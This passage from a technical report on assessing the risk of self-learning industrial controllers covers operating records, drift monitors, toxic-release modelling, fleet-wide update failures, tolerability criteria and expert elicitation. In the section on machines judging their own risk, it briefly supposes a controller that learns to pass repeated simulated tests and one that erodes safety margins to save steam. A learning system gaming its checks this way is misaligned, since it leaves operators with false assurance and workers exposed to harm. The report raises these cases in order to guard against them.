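The last row shows that a claim about the distant future rests almost entirely on the starting confidence.

A fleet owner can use the method to decide how fast to expand. In one example, suited to vehicles in a mine or factory, five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, and these 120 vehicle-months of evidence support another 600 vehicle-months of operation. If ten new vehicles then start work every month, the fleet will complete those 600 in about 10 months. If only three start each month for the first year, the evidence always covers at least the next 15.4 months, which gives the owner more time to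 react.

The method assumes that the system and its use don't change, and that mishaps on different demands are independent. A single mishap removes all the confidence, because it proves that a fault exists. Bishop and colleagues consider freedom from faults plausible only for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes when an obstacle comes too close. For complex systems, they instead use a very low probability of failure on demand, which works over short periods. The method would suit a new design of pressure trip well, but not a controller that changes every night, because each version starts with no operating record. Engineers could count the records of earlier versions only if they showed convincingly that the updates do no harm.

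### Estimating risk during operation

If past evidence loses value so quickly, the system could estimate its risk as it runs. The simplest tool is a drift monitor, which compares recent measurements with those from a reference period and raises an alert when they differ too much. It can respond to near misses long before an accident, but it needs time to detect small changes.

Suppose the column normally has one high-pressure alarm a week, and the monitor raises a flag when there are five or more in a week. If alarms occur at random, the monitor will raise a false flag about once in five years. If the alarm rate triples, the monitor will take more than five weeks on average to raise a flag, and a controller that updates nightly will have changed about 38 times by then. Lowering the threshold to three alarms a week would catch the change sooner, but the monitor would then raise a false flag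 about every three months.

A live risk model feeds current data into something like a fault tree. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) describes a version that Antoine Cailliau and Axel van Lamsweerde developed for ambulance dispatching. Their software measures how often basic obstacles occur, calculates the effect on the system's main goals, and switches to other countermeasures if the probability of meeting a goal falls too low.

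Analysts using a live model still have to choose how much old data to keep. Suppose the column had one overpressure in ten years and then two in three months. Pooling all the data gives 3/10.25 ≈ 0.3 a year, while the last three months alone give 8 a year. If the controller has changed, the pooled figure may be far too low, but two events are very little evidence for the higher one. *CUBICS* (2026) partly addresses this problem for machine-learning components by estimating reliability separately for each type of situation and giving rules for updating the confidence in each estimate. This stops easy conditions from hiding poor performance in hard ones, but leaves less data for each estimate.

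Mahdavi Hezavehi finds that published methods for self-adaptive systems rarely consider estimated risk when choosing how to change the system. Most choose the adaptation with the greatest expected benefit, and several also account for the resources needed to make the change. These findings are a judgement from reading the literature, without a count of papers. Risk here means any effect of uncertainty on objectives, so methods that estimate physical harm may be even rarer.

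Research on adaptive robots has begun to fill the gap. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) describes a European project, RoboSAPIENS, which adds a step called "Legitimate" to the usual cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing. In this step, the system checks a planned adaptation against safety requirements before applying it. One of the project's four test cases is a factory robot that works beside people. Researchers are developing risk models that would let this robot adjust its behaviour and safety measures in real time.

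The paper's own tool uses a large language model to help engineers list uncertainties at the design stage. Sixteen practitioners rated its usefulness 3.75 out of 5 on average, but they did not measure whether it made any robot safer.

### When a machine judges its own risk

A system that estimates its own risk has some advantages. It has the latest data and can respond in seconds, whereas an assessment from the design stage may describe a plant that has since changed. But the errors that affect how the system controls the plant can also affect its risk estimate. For example, a risk model that relies on the same faulty pressure sensor as the controller would show no problem.

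Selection is a less obvious problem. A controller might generate 100 candidate updates overnight, each with a PFD of 0.01, and adopt one that passes 100 simulated demands. On average 37 of them will pass, so the controller will almost certainly find one to adopt, even though every candidate has ten times the old version's PFD. The earlier calculation doesn't protect against this, because its 99% confidence was never justified for these candidates. If the simulated demands are the same every night, the controller may also learn to pass those particular tests.

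A sensible rule would let the controller use its own risk estimate to add precautions but never to relax them. If the estimate is high, the controller could lower the setpoint, restore the reference version or call an engineer. If the estimate is low, the controller still could not widen its own limits, and people would still decide how much risk is acceptable. The rule reduces efficiency somewhat and requires a safe fallback, which not every system has.

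People also have to decide what triggers a fresh assessment. Further training or a changed decision threshold should trigger one, since Salako and Muhammad class both as significant software updates. A new feed gas, a repaired valve or a flag from the drift monitor should too. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Their template for change covers whether the agreed changes are adequate, whether engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and whether the mechanism for making changes is sound. The last point is especially important for a controller that updates itself, since a fault in the updating software can damage every later version.

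If every update triggered a full assessment, a system that updates nightly would always be under assessment. Engineers can instead limit how far the system may change, such as by capping its gain and fixing bounds on its setpoint, and assess the whole range those limits allow. The result holds for every version in that range, but engineers have to base it on the worst one.

### Freeze, batch or keep learning

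The owner of 30 identical columns could freeze the controller, release a reviewed version every three months, or let each controller learn every night. The table assumes 100 feed changes a year on each column, one simulated feed change a minute, and no failures.

| | Frozen | New version every three months | Learning every night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real feed changes met by one version | 3,000 in the first year | 750 | 0.27 on average |
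| 95% bound on the PFD from these | 0.001 | 0.004 | No useful bound |
| Simulated feed changes before release | 3,000 (50 hours) | 3,000 (50 hours) | 480 (8 hours) |
| 95% bound on the PFD from these | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

When the controllers learn nightly, each version runs for only a day, which provides little evidence about that version. The 30 controllers also soon differ from one another, so a year without incidents on one column is no longer direct evidence about the others.

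Past evidence supports the strongest claims when the model is frozen, as long as the plant stays the same. But heat exchangers clog and feed gas changes, so a frozen model can become dangerous even if its software doesn't change. Updating the model in reviewed batches gives up some of that evidence to keep the model current. Reviewers can ask why each version should be no worse than the last, and the old version remains available as a fallback, as the staff at Yokkaichi proposed for their model. An owner who wants the benefits of nightly learning could let a copy learn without access to the valves, then test it and release it with the next batch.

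If the controller on the column itself has to keep learning, the claim should rest on the parts that don't change. The earlier limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵ deaths a year from overpressure doesn't depend on evidence about any version of the controller, as long as no version affects the trip or the relief valve.

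## How is the size of the possible harm estimated?

The estimate of 10⁻⁶ deaths a year for the gas column includes a factor of 0.1 for the chance that someone is present and dies after the trip and the relief valve have both failed. Engineers calculate such a factor with a consequence model, which traces the gas from the vessel to the people it reaches. The model starts from an assumed release, so the calculation is the same whichever software caused the release.

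### From a release to a death

The example below uses ammonia because regulators have published constants for its spread and toxicity. Hydrogen sulphide, the gas in the column, is more poisonous.

1. **Amount released.** Suppose the column holds 500 kg of gas and loses all of it in ten minutes. That is about 110 pounds a minute.
2. **Spread.** EPA's *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999), guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the distance in miles over open country as 0.0607 × Q^0.4923, where Q is the release in pounds a minute. The result is 0.6 miles, or about 1 km. Doubling the release rate extends the distance by only 41%.
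3. **People exposed.** The Dutch public health institute RIVM publishes typical densities for such calculations, such as 1 person per hectare in outdoor areas, 40 in an average industrial area and 70 in a busy housing estate.
4. **Chance of death.** This depends on the concentration C, in milligrams per cubic metre, and the exposure time t, in minutes. For ammonia, RIVM's constants give a score, called a probit, of −15.6 + ln(C² × t). A score of 5 means a 50% chance of death, and each point above or below 5 is one standard deviation on a normal curve.

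| Concentration (mg/m³) | Chance of death after ten minutes |
|---|---|
| 140 | Practically zero |
| 2,900 | 1% |
| 5,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 55% |
| 20,000 | 93% |

The 1 km in the second step is the distance at which the concentration falls to 140 mg/m³, which nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without serious or lasting harm. To count deaths, engineers need a fuller dispersion model that gives the concentration at every point. Suppose it shows 0.1 hectares at about 10,000 mg/m³ and another 0.5 hectares at about 5,000. With one person per hectare, the expected number of deaths is:

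0.1 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.105

That is close to the factor of 0.1 in the column's estimate. The same cloud would kill about four people at a density of 40 people per hectare and about seven at 70. The result also depends on the weather, so RIVM's method repeats the calculation for six types of weather and twelve wind directions.

If gas ignites, it can cause a fire or an explosion instead of a toxic cloud, and engineers calculate the chance of death from the heat or the blast. According to the risk-management company DNV, they use a blast's peak pressure, its impulse (which also reflects how long the pressure lasts) or both.

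### Limits set by physics

Some physical limits on the harm a system can do don't depend on what its software has learned. A vessel can't release more gas than it contains and receives. A robot arm that reaches two metres can't strike someone three metres away, unless it throws something. A ten-tonne vehicle moving at 10 metres a second carries 500 kilojoules of kinetic energy, but if its motor can't drive it faster than 5 metres a second, it can carry at most 125 kilojoules on level ground.

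US rules on chemical accidents base the estimate on a worst case. Plant owners may not consider how likely it is, and they don't have to identify a cause. For a toxic gas, EPA defines the worst case as the loss of the largest vessel's contents in ten minutes. Owners may count passive protection, such as a building that would survive the accident, but not relief valves or valves that close automatically. For flammable gases, the rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program* assumes that the whole quantity explodes as a vapour cloud. Training slides from the California Unified Program (2025) still use the same basis for the quantity released. Because the estimate doesn't depend on the cause or likelihood of the release, it is the same whether a column has a PID controller or a controller that rewrites itself.

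Pressure explosions have a similar limit. *Waves of Safety* (Jablonski, Zacharzewska and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the chemical company Bayer uses to rate the pressure wave from a bursting metal vessel. Engineers multiply the vessel's design pressure, in bar above atmospheric pressure, by its volume in litres. They also ask how far the pressure could rise.

| Expected harm from the pressure wave | Product, if pressure could exceed three times the design value | Product, if pressure can't reach twice the design value |
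|---|---|---|
| Deaths on site | Over 6,000 | Over 30,000 |
| Severe injuries, with death unlikely but possible | 600 to 6,000 | 2,000 to 30,000 |
| Moderate injuries | 200 to 600 | 600 to 2,000 |
| Minor injuries | Under 200 | Under 600 |

One of Bayer's distillation columns has a volume of 2,250 litres and a design pressure of 5 bar, which gives a product of 11,250 bar-litres. Its steam supply can't exceed 6 bar, so even if every outlet is closed, the pressure can reach only 1.2 times the design value. That puts the column in the second row instead of the first, and Bayer kept its SIL 2 interlock instead of upgrading to SIL 3.

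The method covers only the pressure wave, and for a column full of toxic gas, the gas cloud may well do more harm. The method also saves Bayer money by lowering severity ratings, so the pressure limit behind each lower rating needs checking. A steam supply that can't exceed 6 bar is a physical limit, but the controller may be able to change a setting that holds the steam below 6 bar.

The same caution applies to the amount of gas. EPA lets owners take into account procedures that limit how full a vessel is, but a controller that sets the level might overfill it, so the safer figure is what the vessel can physically hold. EPA also acknowledges that releases larger than its worst case may be possible, because it considers one vessel at a time. A true upper limit has to include everything that can flow in before someone stops it. If the invented column's feed kept bringing in 50 kg of gas a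 minute for half an hour after a rupture, the total release would be 2,000 kg instead of 500 kg.

Even so, for a single machine, it is usually easier to put an upper limit on the severity of a failure than on its probability. An engineer can calculate the column's maximum contents from its drawings in an afternoon, but showing that a failure is rare can take thousands of tests, and the result may no longer hold after the next update.

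### When one fault reaches every machine

Limits for single machines say little about a fleet that shares software. Suppose a company has 100 machines, and each fails independently with probability 10⁻³ a year. A bad update that disables all of them at once has a probability of 10⁻⁴ a year. The expected number of failures is:

100 × 10⁻³ + 100 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 a year

The update adds only a tenth to the average, but it has a far larger effect on the chance of losing many machines in the same year.

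| Machines lost in a year | Probability from independent failures | Probability including the update |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| At least 2 | 0.0046 | 0.0047 |
| At least 3 | 0.00015 | 0.00025 |
| At least 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.0001 |

Almost all the risk of losing ten or more machines comes from the update. The company is unlikely to learn this from experience, because such an update would occur on average once in 10,000 years. Losing all 100 machines at once may be worse than losing them one at a time, because repair crews, spare parts and hospital capacity are limited.

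A drawback of the frozen model is that machines that share it also share its faults. The company can reduce the risk by releasing each update to ten machines first. If that reveals nine out of ten bad updates before the rest of the fleet receives them, the chance of losing all 100 machines falls to 10⁻⁵ a year. This early release doesn't help with faults that appear only in rare conditions or on a date after the whole fleet has updated.

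A network can spread a failure between machines that share no software. In the Iberian blackout, knowing the energy stored in any one power plant would not have helped predict how far the disconnections would spread. The physical limit on their spread was the whole connected grid, and a limit that large is not of much use in planning.

Slow damage can also exceed the limit for a single accident. Suppose a solvent pipe has 3 mm of metal to spare and corrosion removes 0.1 mm a year. The spare metal lasts 30 years, so an inspection every ten years is enough. A controller that saves steam by running the solvent hotter might raise the corrosion rate to 0.5 mm a year. The spare metal would then last six years, and the pipe could burst before anyone inspected it. If the same model controlled 30 columns, their pipes would thin at about the same rate, and repairing the first one to leak would not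 make the others safe.

### How much risk is tolerable?

Regulators distinguish the risk to one person from the risk of killing many people at once. For the first, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 policy document from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives three figures for the risk of death:

- 1 in 1,000 a year is the most that workers should normally face.
- 1 in 10,000 a year is the limit for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them.
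- 1 in a million a year is the level below which the risk is broadly acceptable to both groups.

If the same worker is always the one in danger, the column's 10⁻⁶ deaths a year is at the lowest figure. The upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which allows for any number of overpressures, is above that figure but well below the limit for workers. However, these estimates cover only one accident sequence, and the criteria apply to a person's total risk.

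HSE notes that the upper limits rarely constrain industries, because most keep risks well below them. In 1999/2000, for example, the death rate among construction workers was about 1 in 21,000 a year. HSE also treats the limits as guidelines, which need adjusting when a hazard causes wider public concern.

For accidents with many deaths, analysts draw an FN curve, which shows how often accidents kill N or more people. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single major industrial site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this limit on the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable, after improvements, around the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames.

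HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended that single point into a line covering other numbers of deaths, by assuming that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. (COMAH is the set of British regulations on major chemical accidents.) The table applies this line to the fleet of 100 machines, assuming that they are all on one site and that each failure kills one person.

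| Deaths, N | Frequency of N or more a year | Limit a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0047 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The curve drops steeply, then stays flat from ten deaths to 100, where it meets the limit. The update causes the flat part. With 200 machines, the flat part would extend to 200 deaths, where the limit is 0.00005, and the site would exceed that limit. The machines already fail the test for individual risk, because a worker beside one faces a risk of about 1.1 in 1,000 a year.

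If the same machines stood on 100 separate sites, each site's FN curve would show at most one death and no site would exceed HSE's criterion for large accidents, but the update could still kill 100 people. HSE wrote the criterion for major industrial installations and warns that it may not suit very different risks, so a fleet owner would have to draw one curve for the whole fleet.

Safety specialists disagree about whether 100 deaths in one accident should count for more than 100 separate deaths. Comparing expected deaths was the preferred method in the withdrawn guidance, because research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra weight. By that measure the update is a minor problem, since it accounts for 0.01 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.1 from ordinary failures. Expected deaths are a reasonable basis for deciding where to spend money, but an owner who looks only at them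 could easily overlook the update.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires owners to reduce risks between the broadly acceptable and intolerable levels to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE asks owners what more they could do and why they haven't done it. They must adopt a reasonable measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, and mentioned a suggestion that costs of up to ten times the benefit could still be proportionate for the highest tolerable risks.

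Suppose a better trip would cut the column's upper limit from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ deaths a year. Over 20 years it would prevent up to 0.00038 deaths, worth about £630. With the factor of ten, the owner would have to spend at most about £6,300 to prevent those deaths, although avoided damage and clean-up costs would raise that figure.

Releasing updates in stages would be worth far more to the fleet. It would reduce the expected deaths from bad updates from 0.01 to 0.0019 a year. Over 20 years, that would prevent 0.16 deaths, a benefit worth about £270,000. With the factor of ten, this could justify spending up to £2.7 million.

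Both results depend on the estimated probabilities, which are the least reliable numbers in the calculation. HSE therefore expects owners to follow established good practice regardless of their risk estimates. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, links its decisions to the same 2001 framework.

### When the average misleads

If accidents cost a company €1 million in an ordinary year and €1 billion in one year out of 100, the true average is about €11 million a year. But a ten-year record has a 90% chance of containing only ordinary years and averaging €1 million.

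Losses like these have a heavy tail, meaning that the frequency of accidents falls only slowly as their size increases. Analysts often describe such a tail with a power law:

probability that a loss exceeds c = (c/c₀)^(−α)

Here c₀ is the size at which the tail begins and α is its slope. If α is 0.75, a loss ten times as large is about 0.18 times as frequent. Each tenfold step in size then adds about 1.8 times as much to the total loss as the step before, so the largest and rarest losses contribute the most. If α is 1 or less and losses have no upper limit, the average is infinite.

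Power cuts provide good data on the size of harm. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) analyses outages at five US utilities. It estimates costs from the hours customers spent without power, and assumes that the worst possible event is a month-long total blackout. This limit makes the average cost finite, but the average remains very uncertain. The last two columns show the standard error of the average cost of a large event, as a share of that average, for two curves fitted to the tail of the cost distribution.

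| Utility | Years of records | Slope α | Error with a power law | Error with a lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.83 | 144% | 138% |
| 2 | 17.4 | 0.73 | 170% | 153% |
| 3 | 11 | 0.75 | 105% | 65% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.00 | 146% | 89% |
| 5 | 11 | 1.47 | 66% | 13% |

A follow-up paper, *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026), calculates how much data a better estimate would need. Under the power law, utility 2 would need about 370,000 large events to estimate a measure based on the plain sum of customer minutes lost with an error of 10%. At its rate of 73.5 large events a year, collecting that many would take about 5,000 years.

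Their solution is to average the logarithms of the losses, which needs only 200 large events, or less than three years of data. This works well for tracking whether a grid is improving. But someone who has to set aside money or compare expected deaths needs the ordinary average, and calculating that from the logarithms requires an assumption about the largest events. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) argues that extending the trend beyond the largest blackout on record is uncertain but better than ignoring larger blackouts.

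Exponents in other studies look different partly because they use another scale. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) lists values of 1.3 to 2.0 for North American blackouts, 1.6 for New Zealand and 1.8 for China. These describe the probability of a particular size. Subtracting 1 gives the slope α for the probability of exceeding that size, which is 0.3 to 1.0, 0.6 and 0.8 respectively. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* found a slope of 1 for North America, at which every tenfold range of sizes contributes equally to the total.

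Some papers question these fits. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) argues that simple methods applied to all the data give slopes below 1, while methods that focus on the largest blackouts clearly show a finite average. That paper measures size by the number of customers affected, whereas Ahmad and Dobson also count how long each customer had no power, so the two results don't directly conflict. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) cautions that a short span of data may affect the fit.

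Researchers also disagree about what causes the heavy tails. One theory is that grids drift towards a critical state in which a small fault can spread any distance. The 2020 paper instead attributes the tail to city sizes, since a few very large cities contain many of the customers. Hartmann and colleagues consider the question unresolved. The cause matters for prediction because a new type of controller could change how far faults spread but not how many people live in a city.

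### What injury records show

A few severe cases also account for much of the recorded cost of robot injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims through keyword searches and a reading of the accident descriptions. About 85% involved only medical care or at most seven days off work, and one involved a death. The average claim cost $7,718, but the median was $532. Six claims for permanent total disability made up 49% of the total cost, so leaving them out would roughly halve the average.

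Annual claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues couldn't calculate injury rates because they didn't have reliable employee counts for all the employers. They also had no count of robots. Claims per robot would have fallen by about five-sixths if the number of robots tripled, but would have barely changed if it halved.

The claims also undercount injuries. Most very large employers in Ohio, probably including some of the biggest users of robots, insure themselves and are missing from the data. Some injured workers never file a claim, for example because they fear retaliation.

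Only 34 claims, or 3.2%, clearly involved autonomous or automatic robots. The descriptions of another 227 were too vague to classify, so the true share could be as high as 24%. Thirty-four claims in 20 years is an average of 1.7 a year. The yearly rate would be 1.7 claims per thousand robots if Ohio had 1,000 such robots, or 0.017 per thousand if it had 100,000.

National figures have similar gaps. Suresh and colleagues cite a count of 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States from 1992 to 2017. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in federal severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, and finger amputations were among the main injuries. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mostly broke people's legs and feet. Neither count comes with the number of robots or the hours that people worked near them.

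The Ohio researchers recorded whether each robot was mobile, collaborative, caged and powered, but not whether it had learned its behaviour or had recently changed its software, so nobody can calculate a failure rate for self-optimizing machines from their data. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, from NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, says that a standard classification of robot injuries would make cases easier to find and monitor. For self-optimizing machines, the classification would also need to include the software version and when it last changed.

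The newest of these studies was published in 2026, but the claims it covers end in 2020, two years before the controller at Yokkaichi first ran its column for 35 days.

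## What can expert judgement supply when there are no data?

No injury record covers the gas column's learning controller, and each nightly version runs too briefly to build up its own. The owner can still ask people who know amine columns and control software how often they would expect an overpressure. Engineers make the same kind of judgement informally whenever they type a figure such as 0.1 a year into a worksheet. Structured elicitation also records how unsure the experts are and tests how good their judgement is.

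### Asking for a range

It is better to ask experts how many times the pressure would reach the trip's limit if 30 such columns ran for a year than to ask "How safe is the controller?", because nobody could check an answer to the second question. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical application, likewise asks for quantities that could potentially be observed. Its experts gave a median, which they thought the true value was equally likely to fall above or below, and two ranges, which they thought had a 50% and a 90% chance of containing it.

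The wording of the questions also needs care. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the experts discussed the questions as a group and rewrote several, but each then gave estimates to the facilitator in confidence. At a plant, that privacy would keep a junior engineer from repeating the manager's figure.

For a controller that keeps learning, the question should be about the worst version that the fixed limits on gain and setpoint allow.

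### Weighting three experts

The Classical Model, a method developed by the statistician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal seed question is one that nobody can answer yet but whose answer will later become known. For the column, analysts might ask experts to predict how many high-pressure alarms another gas plant will have next month.

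Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, giving for each a value they are 5% sure the truth lies below, a median, and a value they are 95% sure it lies below. These split the possible answers into four bins. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the ten true values would fall into the bins 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 times on average. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. If s is the observed share in each bin and p the expected share, analysts calculate:

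2 × 10 × the sum of s × ln(s/p)

They then compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For expert B below, the result is 0.89, and chance alone would produce a higher value 83% of the time.

The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off, here 0.05.

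| Expert | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 16% |
| B | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 84% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.7 | 0.003 | 0 |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fall outside them. The narrow ranges can't make up for these misses, because the information score changes much more slowly than the calibration score. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* calls a twofold difference in information score very noticeable, whereas B's calibration score is about 460 times C's.

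The experts then estimate how many overpressures a year the learning controller will cause.

| Expert | 5% point | Median | 95% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If analysts spread each expert's probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between these points and weight the experts equally, the combined median is 0.12 a year, and the chance that the true rate is no higher than the column's estimate of 0.1 is 46%. With Cooke's weights, the median is 0.29 a year and the chance is 10%.

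### Does the weighting work on new questions?

Experts need to be tested, because many are not statistically accurate. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate across 33 applications of the model. The test scores do seem to reflect real knowledge. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment at a technical training institution in which teachers scored significantly better than students on technical questions.

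The same paper recounts a comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. It also raises the obvious objection that the comparison measured performance by the method's own scores. Such tests are also usually in-sample, meaning that the same seed questions are used to set the weights and to evaluate the result. The later figure of 32 wins in 33 studies, from Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, is in-sample as well.

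A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to judge them. Eggstaff and colleagues did this for 62 studies, using every possible split, and *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* treats their results as clear support for performance weights. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* reports that, in a study of invasive fish in Lake Erie, the advantage of performance weights shrank on unseen questions but did not disappear. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel and found that chance could not produce the differences between the real experts. Cooke has a stake in these results, but the evidence favours performance weights, though by a smaller margin than 44 out of 45 suggests.

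Ten seed questions are still very few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The weights are therefore uncertain themselves, a problem equal weights avoid.

The questions may also not be independent. If several concern the same plant in the same bad month, an expert who misjudges that month gets them all wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this. As a rough illustration, suppose the ten questions above carry only as much information as five independent ones. Expert C's calibration score then rises from 0.0018 to 0.057, just above the cut-off. C gets 11% of the weight, and the chance that the rate is 0.1 or lower doubles to about 20%.

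For the column, the relevance of the seed questions is a bigger worry than their number. The answers must already be known, so most of the questions will be about conventional controllers. An expert who answers them well may know no more than anyone else about a controller that rewrites itself.

### Linking judgements in a Bayesian network

Experts often find it easier to judge one step in a chain of events than the whole chain. A Bayesian network combines these judgements. Its nodes represent events, its arrows show which events affect which, and each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes.

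This example has five nodes and covers one month on the column, with the trip sharing the controller's pressure sensor:

- **Bad update:** the month's learning has made the controller worse (5%).
- **Low reading:** the shared sensor reads too low (0.1%).
- **Gauge mismatch:** a separate gauge shows a higher pressure than the sensor does (90% if the sensor reads low, 1% otherwise).
- **Trip failure:** the trip would fail if needed (certain if the sensor reads low, 1% otherwise).
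- **Overpressure:** this depends on the first two events, as the table shows.

| Bad update? | Low reading? | Probability of overpressure |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.8% |
| Yes | No | 8% |
| No | Yes | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 60% |

Averaging over good and bad updates gives a 41% chance of overpressure with a low reading and 1.16% without one. The chance of an overpressure that the trip misses is then:

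0.001 × 0.41 + 0.999 × 0.0116 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

Now an operator notices that the gauge and the sensor disagree. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sensor reads low becomes:

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

The sensor is probably still fine, but the chance of an overpressure that the trip misses has risen about 65-fold, from 0.05% to 3.4%. A fault tree with fixed inputs would still give 0.05%. The network can also be used to reason from effects back to causes. If an overpressure occurs and technicians find that the sensor was accurate, the probability of a bad update rises from 5% to 34%.

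The tables can become unmanageably large, since an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows. An ordinary network also can't contain a loop, so it would need a separate copy of the nodes for each time step to show how the controller changes the pressure and then learns from it.

### A sorting station and a barge

In *Automatic Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems*, a TU Wien thesis, Bhosale (2025) tries to avoid asking experts to fill in every table. Software reads a structured description of a factory sorting station, with its conveyor, sensors, programmable controller and robot arm, and builds the network from it. The software could rebuild the network whenever the description changes, which would be useful for plants that change often.

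The probabilities are much weaker than the structure. Bhosale uses failure rates for hardware and an expert range of 2 to 10% a year for human error. For cyberattacks, he rescales scores from a public system for rating software weaknesses. One attack on the programmable controller gets a probability of 0.94 an hour, over 100,000 times that of a hardware failure. At that rate, an attacker would succeed on almost every shift. The score reflects how easy the attack is, without accounting for how often anyone tries it. Bhosale also sets many of the links between nodes with formulas based on how much of the network lies downstream, and acknowledges that these may miss complex interactions.

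In *A novel risk assessment process*, Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues (2021) studied a driverless cargo barge and treated the experts' disagreement as part of the result. They held an eight-hour online workshop with 12 participants. The researchers identified 89 hazards and dropped six as irrelevant or duplicates. Experts rated the frequency and severity of each of the other 83 on scales where one point means roughly a factor of ten, and the researchers added the average ratings to get a risk index. They weighted all the experts equally because, with such new technology, they could not assume that any of them knew more than the others.

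They then divided the standard deviation of the ratings by the square root of the number of experts, as physicists do with repeated measurements, and added the result to the index. If the ratings of 12 experts have a standard deviation of one point, this adds 0.29 points, or a factor of about two. Many of the highest-ranked hazards, such as failures of the systems that detect other ships, involved navigation.

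Raising the risk estimate when experts disagree is sensible, but dividing the measured disagreement by the square root of the number of experts is hard to defend. With 48 experts who disagreed as much, the allowance for disagreement would halve, even though adding people with the same gaps in their knowledge doesn't improve understanding of a new technology. Experts can also agree and all be wrong. Bolbot and colleagues partly account for this by adding at least one point, a factor of ten, when the technology is new or the assumptions are poorly justified. For a learning controller, that fixed allowance would probably matter more than the measured disagreement.

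### Borrowing from work on general-purpose AI

People who assess general-purpose AI, such as large language models, have even less failure data. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the method used for nuclear plants around structured judgement. Its hazard taxonomy starts from a system's capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances (what its connections let it do), and from the impact domains where harm could occur. It then narrows over five levels to specific hazards. For each hazard, assessors consider harm from competence as well as from incompetence. A search for malfunctions could miss harm from competence, such as a column controller saving steam by using up the safety margin.

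Assessors next trace risk pathways step by step, both forwards from a feature of the system to a harm and backwards from the harm. They place each outcome in a likelihood band and in one of six severity bands, which begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Most likelihood bands span a factor of ten. A table converts the two bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors log the assumptions behind each estimate, the quality of the evidence and how far the result would change if an assumption were wrong. If they still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest well-justified estimate.

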